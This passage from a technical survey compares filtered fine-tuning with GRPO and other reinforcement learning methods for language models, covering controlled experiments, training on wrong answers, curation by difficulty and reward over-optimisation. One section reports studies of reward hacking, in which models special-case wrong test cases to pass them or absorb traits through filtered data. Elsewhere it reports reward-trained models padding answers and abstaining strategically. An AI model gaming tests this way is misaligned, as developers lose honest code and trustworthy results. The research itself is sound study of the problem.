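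GRPO did not reduce false answers when the reward penalized "I don't know" as much as a false answer. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Training raised its correct answers to 36.7%, but also raised its false answers to 63.3%, a higher rate than after filtered fine-tuning.

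## Problems with answers a program can check

In the experiments on false statements, probes or other language models decided what was true, and both make mistakes. Math problems allow a cleaner comparison because a program can check the model's final answer against the known one. Developers can use that exact label both to filter examples for fine-tuning and to compute the reward for reinforcement learning. The model can also write all of its own training text. The two methods then have nearly the same ideal target on the training problems, so any difference in results must come from how training approaches that target or how well the model handles new problems.

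The label is exact only for the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step still counts as correct.

### A controlled comparison

Lakshya Chaudhry ran such a comparison in *Is it RL or Data?*, using problems that a program generates. Each problem gives a range of integers and a series of operations, and a model can make a mistake at any step. One problem starts with the numbers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones, keeps those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses their digits and asks for the median. The numbers 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48 remain after the two filters. Their reversed squares are 46, 652, 675, 4201, 61 and 4032, so the answer is 652, the lower of the two middle values.

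Chaudhry started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, and had it answer each problem eight times. He called a problem easy if at least six answers were correct, hard if at most one was, and medium otherwise. The easy training set had 100 easy problems, and the mixed set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard ones. The curated set kept the 73 mixed problems that the model had solved one to seven times out of eight. GRPO mostly learns from such problems anyway.

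For filtered fine-tuning, the starting model wrote 192 answers to each problem, and Chaudhry fine-tuned it on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO ran for 300 updates, each using eight answers to each of eight problems, with no KL penalty. On the easy and mixed sets, each method had 19,200 answers in total. On the curated set, which had fewer problems, filtered fine-tuning had 14,016 answers, while GRPO still had 19,200.

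Chaudhry ran every version with three random seeds but tuned only the filtered method, trying nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each problem set, 27 runs in all, and keeping the best. GRPO used one recipe, taken with small changes from an earlier study. Chaudhry registered hypotheses and predictions before training, but that plan compared the two methods only on the curated set. Chaudhry added the other two comparisons after seeing the test results.

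The test had 300 new problems, 100 from each level of difficulty. The first column of results below gives the main measure, which is accuracy when the model always picks the most probable next token. The second gives the average accuracy of answers sampled randomly from the model. The third gives the share of the first 100 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The last gives the share of answers in the main test that hit the length limit and so counted as wrong. All figures are percentages.

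| Training | Most probable answer | Random answer | Solved in 64 attempts | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 | 4.3 |
| Filtered, easy | 65.9 | 53.5 | 94.0 | 2.4 |
| Filtered, mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 | 96.3 | 2.0 |
| Filtered, curated | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 | 3.1 |
| Filtered in three rounds, curated | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 | 1.6 |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3 | 70.1 | 95.7 | 3.0 |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 | 8.7 |
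| GRPO, curated | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 | 7.6 |

On the main measure, GRPO led by 8.4 points on the easy set, 9.2 on the mixed set and 10.9 on the curated set. One round of filtering hardly changed the model's most probable answers.

Filtering improved the accuracy of random answers by 9 to 12 points, but much of that gain may come from formatting. In a control run, Chaudhry used GRPO to reward any answer that ended with a clearly stated result, right or wrong. The accuracy of random answers rose to 60.3%, higher than any model filtered once, while that of the most probable answers fell to 63.7%. A model that learns to finish and state its result will score better without reasoning any better. The same control scored 93.2% on GSM8K's school arithmetic, compared with 88.0% for the starting model and about 93% for the GRPO models. On the counting problems, though, GRPO's gain depended on the correctness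 label, since a random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%. Each control was run with only one seed.

### Hard problems

GRPO improved results mostly on hard problems. The starting model solved 29% of the hard test problems, and models given one round of filtered fine-tuning solved between 23% and 30%. Models trained with GRPO solved 41% after training on easy problems, 53% after training on the curated set and 58% after training on the mixed set.

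Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples in the filtered data, and five of the 100 problems supplied none. Chaudhry set no limit on samples per problem, so an easy problem could contribute well over a hundred. GRPO draws eight answers each time it trains on a problem, and a rare correct answer in that group gets a large positive advantage. A limit such as 20 correct samples per problem might have helped the filtered method considerably.

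The imbalance can't be the whole explanation, though. The GRPO model that trained only on easy problems still did better on hard ones than any model trained with one round of filtering, including those that had trained on some hard problems.

Curation also failed to help the filtered model, although Chaudhry had predicted that it would close most of the gap with GRPO. The filtered model scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the mixed set. That difference is too small to show that curation did harm, because testing the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by 2.3 points. Curation made no clear difference to GRPO either. On the mixed set, the share of groups with no reward signal rose from 26–29% at the start of training to 61–70% at the end, so most of the uninformative problems were already having no effect on GRPO's training.

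### Fresh samples and other differences

Chaudhry also repeated the filtering for three rounds on the curated set, sampling from the latest model each time. This raised accuracy by 3.2 points, recovering about 30% of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. For random answers, it recovered almost the same share, 7.3 of 25.1 points. The 3.2-point gain is only slightly larger than the variation between machines, and the repeated version also trained on more correct samples and took more update steps.

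The other 7.7 points could have several causes. GRPO drew fresh samples 300 times instead of three, trained on failures as well as successes, used a learning rate five times as high and had more samples on this set. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

GRPO's answers were longer, and the length limit makes the comparison less certain. Even if every overlong answer from the filtered models had been right and every one from the GRPO models wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points on the main test. On a second test with longer problems, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers exceeded the limit, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that test. When Chaudhry later doubled the limit for the curated models, GRPO led by 15.0 points on the main test and by 11.5 on the longer problems.

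The study covers one artificial task and one model with 4 billion parameters, trained with LoRA. Its filtered method also made several passes over a very small set of problems. Chaudhry presents the result as evidence against this particular recipe, and says the computing budget didn't allow testing a filter with fresh samples at every step or one with a limit per problem.

### Reliability and coverage

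The starting model solved 98% of the first 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and none of the trained models beat that. Reinforcement learning made success more reliable without clearly widening the range of problems the model could solve.

A model can have high coverage and still be very unreliable. If it solves a problem only 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Some of those successes may also be lucky, because the program checks only a number and some answers are easy to guess, such as how many values remain. Even the model trained on random rewards, which got fewer than half of the problems right on the main measure, solved 91% of them within 64 attempts.

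The value of coverage depends on whether someone can check the answers when the model is in use. If a program can test each candidate, as it often can with software, the developer can sample until one passes. A forum that posts one reply to each angry message depends instead on reliability.

### Filtering fresh samples at every step

The gap was much smaller in other experiments. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics, on problems from a collection of about 860,000. In each round the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT, their version of repeated filtering, raised the model's average score on three mathematics tests from 23.6% to 52.3%. GRPO raised it to 56.3% and PPO to 52.5%.

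They then changed RAFT in two ways. They weighted each token by how much more or less probable it had become since sampling, and limited how much a single batch could change the model, as PPO does. This version, RAFT++, reached 56.1%, almost the same as GRPO, without training on any wrong answers. Weighting without the limit did worse than plain RAFT. Results were similar for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, with RAFT at 25.9%, RAFT++ at 27.6% and GRPO at 28.4%.

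RAFT++ improved the model faster than GRPO at first, but progress slowed after about 100 rounds. By then the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, had fallen sharply. A model with low entropy keeps writing similar solutions, so it finds few new ones to learn from. When the researchers loosened the limit on how much a token's probability could increase, entropy fell less and the Llama model kept improving for longer.

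Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO outperformed REINFORCE, which they ran with no baseline and a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. The biggest improvement came from dropping problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. On such a problem, REINFORCE only makes the sampled answers less likely, while GRPO makes no update. Dividing the rewards by their spread, another feature of GRPO, made little difference.

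In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO is a form of repeated filtered training. In the usual set-up, the model gets one reward for a whole answer, shared equally among its tokens. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong, the GRPO update reduces to making correct answers more probable and wrong ones less probable, with weights that depend on how often the model succeeds. They tested this by giving all correct and wrong answers equal weight, with fresh samples throughout.

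The version that performed about as well as GRPO trains on correct answers and against wrong ones, so it isn't filtered fine-tuning in the sense used so far. Training on correct answers alone gave less consistent results. The table shows accuracy for two pretrained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
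|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Wrong answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, equally weighted | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |

On arithmetic, GRPO scored only three or four points higher than training on correct answers alone. On Countdown, it scored six points lower with the smaller model and 18 points higher with the larger one, so fresh samples don't always eliminate the difference between the two methods.

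The arithmetic results may also partly reflect formatting. Samineni and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model built for mathematics, scored 0.07% on GSM8K before training and over 80% after. Such a model can surely do school arithmetic, so it probably had to learn to write its answer in the expected form, which any of these methods can teach.

They also offer an explanation for GRPO's long answers. If training divides an answer's reward by its length, each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token in a short one, so wrong answers tend to grow. On Countdown, wrong answers became longer when training used them, but not when it used only correct answers. Chaudhry's version of GRPO didn't divide by the length of each answer, and its answers still became longer, so there must be other causes.

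### What wrong answers contribute

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, isolated the effect of failures more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, sampling eight new answers per problem. They trained one version only on the correct answers, which amounts to filtered fine-tuning with constant resampling, and another only on the wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a competition with 30 problems.

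| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on correct answers alone achieved most of GRPO's single-attempt gain but reduced coverage. On MATH, the share of problems that the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts rose from 3.1% to 8.8%. Training only against wrong answers was about as good for a single attempt and preserved coverage. The AIME differences at 256 attempts amount to one to four problems, so they are weaker evidence.

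A small example shows why the two kinds of training affect variety differently. Suppose the next step of a solution can be a common correct one with a probability of 0.4, a rare correct one with a probability of 0.1, or a wrong one with a probability of 0.5. If the model samples the common correct step and training rewards it, that step's score rises by 0.6 and the rare correct step's score falls by 0.1. If the model samples the wrong step and training penalises it, its score falls by 0.5, and the scores of the common and rare correct steps rise by 0.4 and 0.1. Rewarding one good solution therefore takes probability from other good ones, while penalising a bad one shifts probability to the alternatives that were already plausible under the model.

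Training against wrong answers alone works only if a correct continuation is already plausible. On Countdown, where Samineni and colleagues' starting models almost never succeeded, models trained this way stayed at zero accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy declined when they continued such training for hundreds of updates. Giving correct answers a small weight avoided the decline and produced the best overall results. All their models came from the Qwen family, which is already strong in mathematics.

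Some wrong answers may be more useful than others. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), an earlier study by Hamdan and Yuret found that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The paper's own method trains a separate model to write wrong solutions whose reasoning looks plausible.

### Choosing problems by difficulty

Another explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage is that it selects better training problems. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, tested this on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL models, which read both images and text. Each model answered every question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. GRPO learns almost entirely from medium questions, while ordinary supervised training learns from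 all three kinds.

The tasks were naming the object in a photograph and locating an object from a description. The researchers also tested the trained models on unfamiliar material, such as drawings and sculptures of the same kinds of object. With the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on unfamiliar material was 57.6% after supervised training on all the questions and 59.5% after GRPO. Supervised training on medium questions alone reached 60.4%, and on easy and medium questions 62.1%. The four methods ranked in the same order with the smaller model.

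Hard questions caused most of the drop in accuracy on artistic images. They made up only 13.5% of the data for photographs, and reducing them to 5% still left that accuracy 3.7 points lower than removing them completely. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on hard questions raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7 points but lowered it on artistic images by 14 points.

These supervised models trained on the dataset's correct labels, not on their own samples. The model gives a low probability to a label it failed to produce in eight attempts, and training on such unlikely text causes large parameter updates, as in the earlier example of unfamiliar slang. Lu and colleagues measured much larger gradients on hard questions throughout training. Removing hard questions therefore removes the text that the model would hardly ever have written.

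Filtering a model's own samples does much of this curation automatically, because a problem the model never solves adds nothing to the training data. This probably explains why curation helped Lu and colleagues but not Chaudhry. Chaudhry's filtered data had no unfamiliar solutions to remove, and curation removed useful problems along with uninformative ones.

In one comparison, Lu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on a model's own filtered samples against GRPO, using school math and science problems with images. With the smaller model, filtering averaged 47.6% over six tests and GRPO averaged 48.1%. With the larger model, the averages were 53.2% and 53.1%. Training on a stronger model's correct solutions to problems of medium difficulty did better than either method, averaging 50.1% with the smaller model and 55.3% with the larger. Text from a more capable model can help when the problems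 aren't too far beyond the model being trained.

### Why the studies disagree

The next table shows GRPO's lead, in percentage points, over training only on correct answers the model wrote itself. The lead is measured on the accuracy of the model's most probable answer for the counting task, and on each study's main single-attempt accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task and starting model | Training problems | New samples for the filter | GRPO's lead |
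|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, Qwen3-4B-Base | 73 to 100 | Once | 8.4 to 10.9 |
| Counting, Qwen3-4B-Base | 73 | Three rounds | 7.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain RAFT | About 860,000 | Every round | 4.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT++ | About 860,000 | Every round | 0.2 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7,500 | Throughout | 2.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B | 7,500 | Throughout | 4.2 and 3.3 |
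| Countdown, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B | 8,000 | Throughout | −6.3 and 17.9 |

Apart from Countdown, reinforcement learning's lead is largest where the filter used old samples and few problems, and both factors probably matter. A model that makes several passes over correct solutions to 100 problems can memorise them without getting much better at new ones, and the theory that gives both methods the same target applies only to the problems used in training. Xiong and colleagues kept giving their model new problems and never trained it on more than four answers to the same problem in a round. That limit also kept easy problems from dominating.

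Differences in measurement don't explain the disagreement. Xiong and colleagues scored randomly drawn answers, and by that measure Chaudhry's gap is even wider, at 25 points on the curated set.

Details that look minor can matter as much as the choice between filtering and reinforcement learning. The weighting and the limit on updates raised RAFT's score by 3.8 points, while adding wrong answers and GRPO's other features to that version raised it by only another 0.2. The Countdown results are harder to explain. A model that starts near zero may train on whichever solutions it happens to find first, which would make the result depend heavily on luck. Repeating those runs with several seeds would show whether the 18-point gap is real.

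A direct test would run RAFT++ on Chaudhry's problems with the same number of samples. If RAFT++ matched GRPO, stale samples and the lack of a limit per problem would account for most of the difference. If a large gap remained, GRPO's use of wrong answers would be the most likely cause.

### Pipelines that use both

Developers often alternate the two methods. DeepSeek made this pattern well known in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a pretrained model on a small set of long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It sampled solutions from the resulting model, kept the correct and readable ones, added text for other tasks, and fine-tuned the pretrained model again on all of this data. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning.

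The first stage gives the model a usable format and enough successes for reinforcement learning to start. Reinforcement learning then makes those occasional successes reliable. Samineni and colleagues' Llama 3.2 1B had too few successes on Countdown, scoring zero both before training and after every method they tried.

Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on filtered solutions then transfers those successes to it. The developer can also discard solutions with faults that the reward ignored, such as switching languages halfway through, and add other training data. In the earlier experiment on German problems, samples from a reinforcement-trained model closed most of the gap, which suggests that the fresh copy keeps much of the gain.

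*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, the report on a model for physical-world agents, describes similar roles for the model's training stages. One stage of reinforcement learning is meant to draw out reasoning, and another uses more specialised rewards. The filtered fine-tuning is meant to make that reasoning a normal part of the model's behaviour.

Filtering can also work on parts of an answer. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix software problems, a task in which a program runs tests to check each repair. A stronger model had produced the training attempts, each with many steps such as opening a file or editing code. An ordinary filter throws away every failed attempt, even if most of its steps are sound. The researchers instead had Claude Sonnet 4 mark the harmful steps in 5,000 failed attempts. They left those steps in the text as context but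 didn't train the model to imitate them.

| Training data | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 5,000 successful attempts | 30.9 |
| The same, plus 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5 |
| The same, plus 5,000 failed attempts without harmful steps | 32.2 |

Step filtering scored 1.3 points higher than the ordinary filter, which is a small gain because two models that differ only in their training seed can differ by about 1.1 points. The method relied on Claude to identify harmful steps, but in a check against 444 steps that people had labeled, Claude found only 28% of the harmful ones. When the researchers also removed the steps Claude marked in successful attempts, the score fell to 29.4%, perhaps because many of those steps had been useful.

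Most of the improvement over the starting model came from imitating the stronger model, even when its attempts failed. Training only on failed attempts, with every step included, raised the score from 7.0% to an average of 28.5% over three trained models. Slinko and colleagues didn't follow the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so their experiment doesn't show whether the extra 1.3 points would remain after such training.

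## When the label is met but the aim is not

Every label leaves something out, so training can increase the share of texts that meet the label without achieving what the developer wanted. Filtered fine-tuning can pass on habits that the label doesn't cover, and reinforcement learning can train the model to write texts that the scorer overrates. Filtering over many rounds carries both risks.

### Honest solutions that taught a model to cheat

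Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the expected answer for 10, 20 and 0. Correct code fails that test, so to pass it the model has to add code that recognises the test's input and returns the wrong answer. The researchers counted this as a hack.

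To collect training text, the researchers added a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) telling the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing its solution. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones and discarded any remaining hacks. Another language model labeled the solutions, and a manual check found two or three hacks it had missed. The final set had 146 honest solutions.

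They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on this set, either keeping the system prompt in the training examples or removing it, and tested it on new problems of the same kind. Training with the prompt reduced hacking, while training without it increased hacking significantly, even though every example ended in an honest solution.

The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. In half of the kept examples the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, it considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, then wrote correct code. When the model is trained on such reasoning without the system prompt instruction that led to it, it learns to reason this way unprompted.

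This could outweigh the honest endings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model thinks about passing the tests on 10% of problems and hacks 30% of those, but hacks only 2% of the rest. Its overall hacking rate is 4.8%. If training raises the share of problems with such thoughts to 50% and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 16%. The honest endings would have to prevent 70% of those hacks just to bring the rate back to 4.8%.

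Training on the same 146 solutions made GPT-4o hack more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hack less. That fits the example, because a model that already reasons about the tests most of the time has little more to learn from the reasoning. All three models still hacked more than they did after training with the system prompt.

Removing the prompt before training means that the examples are no longer quite the model's own samples, because the model wrote them under a different instruction. Training on them can leave the model worse than it was, even after filtering. For example, a forum operator might tell the model to calm users at any cost, discard replies that contain false promises, and train on the rest without the instruction.

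Azarbal and colleagues report that this training produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. A commenter objected that the ordinary training kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so the model may have learned to hack only on request. The objection seems right, and the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they do not think it explains why leading models hack today. They have not trained a model on the solutions without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning causes the effect.

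Reinforcement learning also reinforces the reasoning that comes before a rewarded answer, so Azarbal and colleagues worry that it could have the same effect even with a perfect reward. Their experiment doesn't test this. Reinforcement learning normally uses the same prompt for sampling and training, which was the arrangement that reduced hacking in their experiment.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

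A reader could have noticed the talk of test cases in those examples, but Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can also pass through data in which a reader would notice nothing. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They tell a model, the teacher, in a system prompt that it loves cats, and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the prompt about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

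The filter can't remove the trait because the trait slightly changes which digits the teacher picks. According to Nief and colleagues, another team found that the effect disappears if training skips the tokens on which the teacher and an unprompted model would make different predictions. The adjustments that make those digits more likely apparently also make "cat" more likely, because both depend on the same parameters. That connection would be specific to one model, so the trait should not pass to a student with a different starting model. Azarbal and colleagues relied on this when they tried their data on other models. Some of the effect carried over, so it could not have been purely subliminal.

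Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. It depended on the rank of the LoRA update, which sets how many parameters training adds. A preference for cats passed to the student best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at all. Training all the parameters removed the effect. It also depended on the system prompt. At the best rank, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. The effect appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B but not in Llama 3.1.

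Cloud and colleagues found subliminal transfer more consistently in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the findings about LoRA may not apply there. For most developers, a subliminal trait is probably a smaller risk than the visible habits that a filter lets through. Still, checking every training example for a trait cannot guarantee that the model won't acquire it.

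### How true quality rises and then falls

The risk in optimising a learned score is easier to measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They used its choices between pairs of texts to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

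The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model to the optimised one. Let R be the gold reward, measured in standard deviations, with the starting model's average set to 0. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation raises true quality at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation later lowers it. Both depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

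The table uses invented values: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning. At d = 2, best-of-n gives 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.00, and reinforcement learning gives 2 × (0.6 − 0.24 × 0.693) = 0.87.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Samples needed for best-of-n | True quality, best-of-n | True quality, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | 1.35 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
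| 4 | 2 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | over a billion | – | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10 | – | – | 0.47 |

Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here. Reinforcement learning peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, which gives d = 4.48.

Part of the shortfall is luck. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, the highest-scoring text will usually owe some of its score to the noise. If both are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for true quality and 0.5 for the noise, a text that scores 3 points above average is on average only 2 points better in true quality. The true gain is therefore smaller than the gain in score, but more optimisation would still always help.

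The fall needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues think it happens mostly because optimisation produces texts unlike any the proxy learned from. Suppose that in the forum's comparisons, replies with one apology usually beat replies with none. A reward model might learn to score a reply higher for every added apology, which does no harm until the language model starts writing replies with six. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem in a real model, which filled its answers with true but irrelevant facts when the reward counted true claims.

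Larger proxies and more comparison data raised the peak in true quality, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence

With the values in the table, reinforcement learning needs 4.6 nats of KL divergence to reach the true quality that best-of-16 reaches with 1.84. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same gain. Best-of-n only chooses among texts the starting model wrote, so its divergence grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the model the previous update produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number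 of steps. Some of that divergence may come from changes to the text that neither reward measures.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and best-of-n at the same proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality.

The divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula,

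KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which for n = 16 gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.84 nats. It assumes that the n texts are independent samples from the starting model and that no two get the same score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper limit. With a label that says only civil or uncivil, ties are common. At a base rate of 23%, the best of 16 replies is civil 98.5% of the time, and the actual divergence is 1.37 nats.

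### Tests on newer models

GPT-3 and its small reward models are long out of date, but newer work has found the same pattern. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study centred on GRPO, reports a similar rise and fall in models trained for legal reasoning. The model switched to a different kind of output, which the paper's subtitle calls strategic abstention, rather than simply getting worse at law. Algorithms such as DPO are affected too, although they train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits these algorithms, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences.

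In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and studied how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The best of m draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts, so they can't support a gain much above √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations, however hard the developer optimises. Even if every text could answer every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this ceiling only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

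The measured peaks followed this shape closely. When the labels had no noise, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of their variation, though one based on ln M did nearly as well. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, and also reweighted those samples to approximate ideal reinforcement learning. They did not train a model against the proxy or use human judges, so their result is better evidence about the limits of the data than about what PPO or GRPO would do in practice.

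Many reward models are now language models that write out a judgment, sometimes after reasoning about it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that models that reason first were better at judging a fixed set of texts but usually worse as a training signal. Partly trained reward models sometimes gave better results than fully trained ones, and larger reward models helped even when they were bigger than the model being trained. As in Gao and colleagues' study, a learned gold model judged the results.

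### Filtering over many rounds

Filtering can also over-optimise a score. If the model trains on the best of 16 samples and learns that distribution exactly, each of its new samples scores as high as the best of 16 from the original model. The best of 16 new samples is then equivalent to the best of 256 original ones. After five rounds, each sample is equivalent to the best of about a million, and the model is 12.9 nats from where it started. With the best-of-n values used above, true quality would be 0.90 after one round, 1.00 after two, 0.88 after three and 0.37 after five.

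In the ideal case, a strict and consistent pass/fail label wouldn't cause this decline, because a second round of filtering changes nothing. The danger comes from repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring outputs. Real training also falls short of its target each round, which slows both the improvement and the decline.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a similar result for generative models in general. A model retrained only on curated samples of its own output converges to the texts or images with the highest reward, and the variance of the reward shrinks to zero. The reward in the proof is the one used for selection, so if a flawed classifier supplies it, the model converges to whatever that classifier scores highest. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) adds that the outputs also lose variety, and that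 mixing in real data only partly restores it.

### Remedies and how well they work

A judge that played no part in training can detect over-optimisation, though it can't prevent it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward kept rising after the gold reward peaked, so a developer would have had to check the gold reward to know when to stop. The hate-speech study used the same classifier for reward and score, and had only a small set of human ratings to check it against. The forum operator could have people rate a sample of replies at regular intervals and keep the version they rate highest. The generative reward model results suggest that developers should also choose a reward model by training with it and judging the trained model's text, because the reward model's accuracy on fixed examples can be misleading.

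The judge also has to avoid the scorer's mistakes. *Better Call Reward* points out that a lay reader will think a text full of case citations and Latin is authoritative, whether or not it is correct, which is the same error as in the reward. Only a lawyer's rating would reveal the problem.

Another remedy is to collect new labels on the model's latest texts and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same distance d into k stages, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the true quality. At d = 4.48 in the invented example, three stages would raise the true quality from 1.08 to 2.26. This prediction is surely optimistic, because it assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea with a simulated gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but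 the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation.

Evidence for limiting drift is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty improved true quality no more than stopping early would have, and it widened the gap between the proxy's score and the gold reward. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. Under Aouad and colleagues' theory, the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But a limit that suits best-of-n would be far too strict for reinforcement learning, so the developer would still have to find the right limit by testing.

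When several reward models score a text, it is less likely to score well because of one model's mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this helps, and Eisenstein and colleagues (cited in Aouad et al.) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share some mistakes, which would explain why some reward hacking remains.

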